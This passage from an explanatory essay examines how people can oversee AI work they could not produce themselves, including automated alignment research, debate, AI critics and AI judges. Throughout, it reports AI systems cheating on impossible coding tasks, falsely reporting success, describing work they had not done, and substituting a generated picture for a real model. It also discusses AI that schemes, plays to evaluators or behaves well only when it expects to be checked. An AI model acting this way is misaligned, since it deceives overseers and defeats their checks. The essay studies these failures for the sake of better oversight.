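Longer-term evidence on students is worrying but less certain. Fortune (2026) reports on a study of 26,811 Chinese students aged roughly 12 to 18. When students took up AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and they finished their homework 30% faster, but within six months their monthly exam scores had fallen by 20%. Scores were lowest after two years. Students who turn to AI may also be losing interest in school, which would make AI look more harmful than it is.

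Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) made a comparison that partly addresses this problem. FutureEd reports that after ChatGPT's release, students' results in supervised exams fell to about 60% on maths word problems, which are easy to give to a chatbot, but did not fall on graphing problems. A general decline in maths ability or motivation should have affected both. The researchers couldn't confirm which students had used AI, but the pattern is what one would expect if students had stopped practising word problems.

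These students presumably kept using AI, so the studies don't show how quickly they would recover their skills if they stopped. Experienced workers may recover a skill faster than trainees learn it, because they have done the work before. The engineer who no longer needed their skills expected the skills to come back if necessary, but hadn't tested this.

### Practising the skills that review uses

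Reviewers don't need every skill that the work once required. Shen and Tamkin's quiz focused on debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, because they thought these mattered most for overseeing AI. They gave less weight to writing code, since an AI can supply the exact wording of a command. Similarly, a bookkeeper needs to know how sales tax works and notice when an entry includes it twice, but she doesn't need to type quickly.

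People can probably practise finding errors without doing all of the original work. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) contains an exercise that employers could adapt. Beginners built a program with AI, and the experimenter then switched off the AI and planted a bug that made the program show courses nobody had enrolled in. The beginners had 30 minutes to find the cause and fix it by hand. The planted errors that test a bookkeeper's catch rate could give her similar practice.

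Noticing what an answer leaves out may be harder to practise separately. The headteacher who overlooked the easier exam needed practice in thinking of explanations, and she gets less of that practice when an AI offers one immediately. She might need to work through some questions from the beginning herself. Some engineers at Anthropic already occasionally solve a problem by hand even though they know Claude could do it.

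Nobody knows how much of this practice is enough. In Poland, doctors did 47% of their examinations without AI in the months after it arrived. If the fall in detection was real and AI caused it, doing nearly half the work unaided did not prevent it. A bookkeeper who redoes 15 entries a week would do a far smaller share unaided, but she would find out where she had gone wrong, whereas an endoscopist who misses a growth usually doesn't. Her manager could test her without AI on the kinds of errors she is supposed to catch, once before the system arrives and then every few months.

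## Supervising work the reviewer could not have produced

The bookkeeper's manager can test her because somebody in the office still knows how to enter an invoice. If her reviewing gets worse, the office can go back to doing the books by hand. Some AI work may have no such fallback, because people couldn't do it without the AI, or couldn't do it in time.

The clearest example is alignment research, which studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend. Companies want AI to do much of this research, partly because human researchers are slow and scarce. The blog post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls this the companies' main alignment strategy. Today's AI would help show whether the next system is safe to use, and that system would then help with its successor. At some point people would be approving alignment research they could not have produced, about systems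 more capable than they are.

### Judging the output and judging the process

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of evaluation, using the example of checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate. You could evaluate the output by reading the book and trying to follow its claims. You could also evaluate the process that produced it by asking who wrote it, what reputation they have and whether other physicists reviewed it, which is all most people could do.

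In practice the two kinds of evaluation depend on each other. A detective may believe Bob's alibi partly because his story is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts that he could invent such a story. If Bob were far cleverer than she is, the same story would be much weaker evidence.

Researchers who review a colleague's work also use evidence about how it was produced, perhaps without noticing. They usually know the colleague was trying to get the right answer, so they can concentrate on honest mistakes. Carlsmith points out that reviewers may have less such evidence about an AI, which might have learned to produce whatever evaluators like. Reviewers would then have to inspect its output more closely than a colleague's.

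When people can't judge the output well, evidence about the process that produced it matters more. Researchers can look inside a model for signs of what it is trying to do. They can also study how its behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not at level 3. They could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that an AI with good results on levels 1 and 2 will also do well on level 3, though level 3 might require something the easier problems don't. The method fails if an AI deliberately behaves well only where it expects people to check, a danger Carlsmith treats separately.

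### Why concepts are harder to evaluate than experiments

Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of evaluating research depends mainly on what people can do besides think about it.

| Kind of work | How people can judge it | Example from AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a score | See whether the number went up | Making a model cheat less often on a set of tests |
| Ordinary science and mathematics | Run more experiments, test predictions, check the calculations | Showing that a model trained on insecure code also misbehaves in other ways |
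| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Deciding whether all the evidence adds up to a good case that a system is safe |

Difficult ideas can still be easy to test. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research in this sense because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions. His examples of conceptual research are philosophy, forecasting the long-term future and some political debates. Disagreements in those fields last much longer than they usually do in physics, which suggests that thinking and arguing are fairly weak ways to evaluate an answer. A forecast will eventually turn out right or wrong, but that doesn't help someone who has to act on it now. The councillors judging the memo on free buses were in much the same position.

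Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic because he thinks AI could do a lot of experimental safety research before anyone has to trust it with conceptual work. Some of those experiments could test ways of evaluating conceptual work. The post by frmsaul suggests a similar division of labour, in which AI works on problems with a measurable result while people decide which results are worth measuring and why.

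The boundary is less clear in practice. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that a routine-looking task such as searching a model for bad behaviour involves many judgement calls. Someone has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a realistic situation and interpret what the model does. If an AI makes these choices, people may see a number go up without knowing whether it measures anything they care about.

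### How review could fail without deception

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute assume for the sake of argument that the AI isn't trying to sabotage the research. They still think reviewers could approve a badly wrong safety assessment, meaning an estimate of how likely a new system is to be scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Human researchers make mistakes too, but an AI's mistakes might be harder to find for four reasons.

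Training a model on human approval can leave it making mostly the mistakes that reviewers miss. If reviewers always reject reports with small samples but seldom ask whether the test questions resemble real use, the model will learn to use large samples, but the training will do little to discourage unrealistic questions.

AI can also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers may not think to look for them. In one of the paper's examples, an AI writes a test to check whether another AI is scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py". If the other AI can see the file name, it can tell it is being tested. That is easy to fix once somebody notices, but AI models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so they might also recognise a test from clues a human reviewer would never check.

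Some arguments may be beyond human reviewers. An AI might defend a safety method using concepts that people don't have, or rules of thumb it learned from more data than anyone could read. When a formal mathematical proof is too long for people to read, a computer can still check each step against fixed rules. There are no such rules for deciding whether an AI will behave well in situations nobody has tested.

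Finally, AI outputs may share their mistakes, because the same model or very similar ones produced them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each paper on its own would halve the odds. Ten independent papers would reduce the odds to 1 to 1,024, a chance of about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are worthless and the chance of scheming is still 50%:

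chance of scheming = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

That is about fifty times higher, yet a reviewer could read all ten papers carefully without finding an error in any of them.

An AI could also produce far more than ten papers, and hurried reviewers would probably catch even less.

Other sciences recover from mistakes because later work corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves, until experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. Safety researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake, because a company could release a dangerous system before anyone discovers that its safety assessment was wrong.

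These are mostly arguments about what could happen, and the evidence for them is uneven. The argument about shared mistakes has the best support, since Shi and colleagues found that two AI models' errors overlapped more than people's errors overlapped with an AI's. Bowkis and colleagues also cite developers' tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. But they acknowledge that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch.

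*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers some indirect evidence about work that looks better than it is. It compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. When experts judged proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the AI's proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The experts evidently saw past the presentation, but a reviewer with less expertise might have found that harder.

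### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people who talked to an AI model while answering difficult questions did better than either people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped, which would be good news for anyone hoping to supervise an AI that knows more than they do.

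In *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. This doesn't show that cross-examination hurt, because people may have asked more when a question was hard. But it does suggest a simpler explanation for the good results, which is that people answered the questions they already knew the answers to and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

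Suppose an AI gets 70 of 100 questions right, including 28 of the 40 whose answers a particular person knows. If she answers those 40 herself and defers to the AI on the other 60, of which it gets 42 right, she will score 82. That is 12 more than the AI, and she doesn't have to judge any of its arguments. If a later model gets all of her 40 right and 54 of the other 60, the score will be 94 with or without her, so her strategy, though still sensible, will no longer provide any oversight.

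Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments on subjects that few participants knew about: law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. In the first, 192 people each answered four questions alone and then questioned an AI whose original answers were right 75% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, so they would have done slightly better by accepting the AI's original answers.

The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the AI's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the AI simply gave the right answer this time. In 40, people caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. So people can sometimes correct an AI on a subject they don't know, but looking for contradictions won't work on an AI whose mistakes are consistent with each other.

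The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each one, they gave an initial view, read an answer from GPT-4, and then had about 20 minutes to research the question online without AI. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, written by the same model.

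| | Share of questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| AI's answer, accepted every time | 75% |
| AI's answer plus online research | 74% |
| AI's answer plus online research with an AI-written list | 73% |
| Online research alone (10 people) | 73% |

Researching all 48 questions for 20 minutes each would take 16 hours, and on average people did no better than someone who accepted every answer. Their research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. This happened even though later participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. For example, an answer about surgery might make four true claims and one false one, and someone who confirms the true claims may feel surer of a conclusion that depends on the false one.

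Confirmation bias may not be the whole explanation, because a wrong answer to a hard question can have evidence in its favour. People moved towards the AI's answers less when those answers were wrong, so their research helped somewhat. The list of things to look up may have failed because its suggestions were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them would help a non-expert.

The two best performers in the whole study, who got about 90% and 88% right, were among the ten people who worked without AI. Their scores show that a good researcher with no special training could answer most of the questions, which makes the failure to improve on the AI harder to excuse. They don't show that avoiding AI made these two better, because the ten were a separate, small group.

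### Having an AI point out the flaw

People may not have to find the flaws themselves. The alignment researcher Jan Leike gives the example of an AI that has written a large program (*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, 2023). A person would struggle to find all its bugs, but if a second AI points to a faulty line and supplies an input that makes the program fail, the person can check by running the program on that input. Christiano relied on the same idea in his exchange with Wentworth.

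Leike thinks alignment research is also easier to judge than to produce. If it weren't, he argues, researchers could hardly persuade each other of anything, and everyone would have to think of each idea independently. He reports an experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques, though he describes the effect as still fairly subtle.

He has doubts too. Confirming a bug sometimes requires a test so complicated that the reviewer needs another AI to check the test, and it is hard to know when she should stop trusting these assistants. The approach also depends on the critic finding the flaw, since the reviewer has nothing to confirm if the critic reports no bugs.

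Relying on a reviewer to find flaws in an AI's answer may be a serious weakness. *Confirmation bias* cites a 2025 study by Sinha and colleagues in which AI models often failed to show what was wrong with subtly incorrect programs, even when they could write correct ones from scratch.

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Earlier studies found that people judged better after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser, but those advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time, which is unusually often. Debate is much harder to justify when the adviser argues for the answer it would normally give and is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which any such method had beaten a modern adviser of this kind.

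Their first experiment included a simple version of debate. Half of the participants read the AI's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They got 73% right, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did clearly better on the questions the AI had originally got wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that analysis. Debate may therefore be useful where missing an error would be very serious, even if it barely changes overall accuracy. Jain and colleagues' result with fact-checkers was less hopeful. Reading both sides kept the fact-checkers from over-relying on a wrong verdict, but they also lost the benefit of a right one.

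Engels and colleagues found in 2025 that AI judges did no worse as the debaters became more capable, which is also somewhat encouraging. However, the questions stayed equally difficult, and people want debate because more capable AI will take on harder questions.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that debate in its present form suits a safety assessment. Breaking the assessment into smaller questions still leaves some that experts would dispute, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. People also have to combine the answers, and debate has no good way to account for several pieces of evidence that depend on the same assumption.

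### Letting AI judge AI's research

An organisation could also let an AI make the final judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models judge proposals for safety research. Ten safety researchers scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other, out of five.

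Other researchers scored the same proposal higher in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between about 40% and 60%, so Fable 5 was only just above that range.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the research. When Baig and colleagues reversed the order of two proposals, the models' estimates of the probability that researchers would prefer a given one changed by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to.

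Before discussing the research proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, barely more than chance. The results therefore don't show that people judge proposals reliably. The 77% applies to cases where one of them saw a clear difference. Anthropic says the project concentrated on cases where people agree because the right answer is otherwise unclear. One commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 couldn't search the web. The test compares AI with experts' fairly quick opinions and doesn't show which projects would have succeeded.

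AI models may also favour their own work. Researchers have found signs of this in simulated hiring. According to The Irish Times' *What if AI prefers CVs written by AI?* (2026), applicants who used the same AI model as the recruiter were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with CVs written by people. If the model that writes a safety report also reviews it, its approval may reflect this preference as well as mistakes it makes in both roles. Using a different company's model might reduce the preference, but the two models may still overlook many of the same errors.

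An AI judge can be useful when there is something definite to check. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University set nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems and had GPT-6 Astra judge the resulting 135 papers. The judge found that 114 failed basic standards of scientific integrity, mostly because they described work the AI hadn't done. Some gave figures that contradicted the AI's own logs, which a person can confirm by opening the log, as Leike hoped. Human scientists agreed with the judge about broader scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. GPT-6 Astra also passed 11 of its own 15 papers but no more than six from any other system. It may have been the best system, but a study with a different judge would be more convincing.

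The Center for AI Safety also built an AI judge for a test of how well AI does freelance jobs, but *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concluded that human judges were still necessary. One job asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and a picture made from it. GPT-5.5 submitted a crude, misshapen model and an attractive picture that it had made with an image generator. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* notes that a reviewer has to open the model and inspect its geometry to catch the substitution, and that an AI judge has the same limits as the AI workers it evaluates. A client who couldn't have built the model would still see that it was wrong once she opened the file.

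A safety assessment has no equivalent file to open, but people can at least test their review methods before relying on them. Leike suggests planting subtle flaws in some answers and randomly assigning reviewers to work with or without AI help. Carlsmith suggests using problems that specialists can judge but the reviewers can't, as do Bowkis and colleagues. For example, physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce its recent results with help from an AI that hasn't seen those results, and string theorists could mark their answers. If the physicists failed, nobody should trust the same method with a safety assessment. If they succeeded, that would be encouraging, but researchers would still have to guess how well the method works on problems that no specialist can mark.
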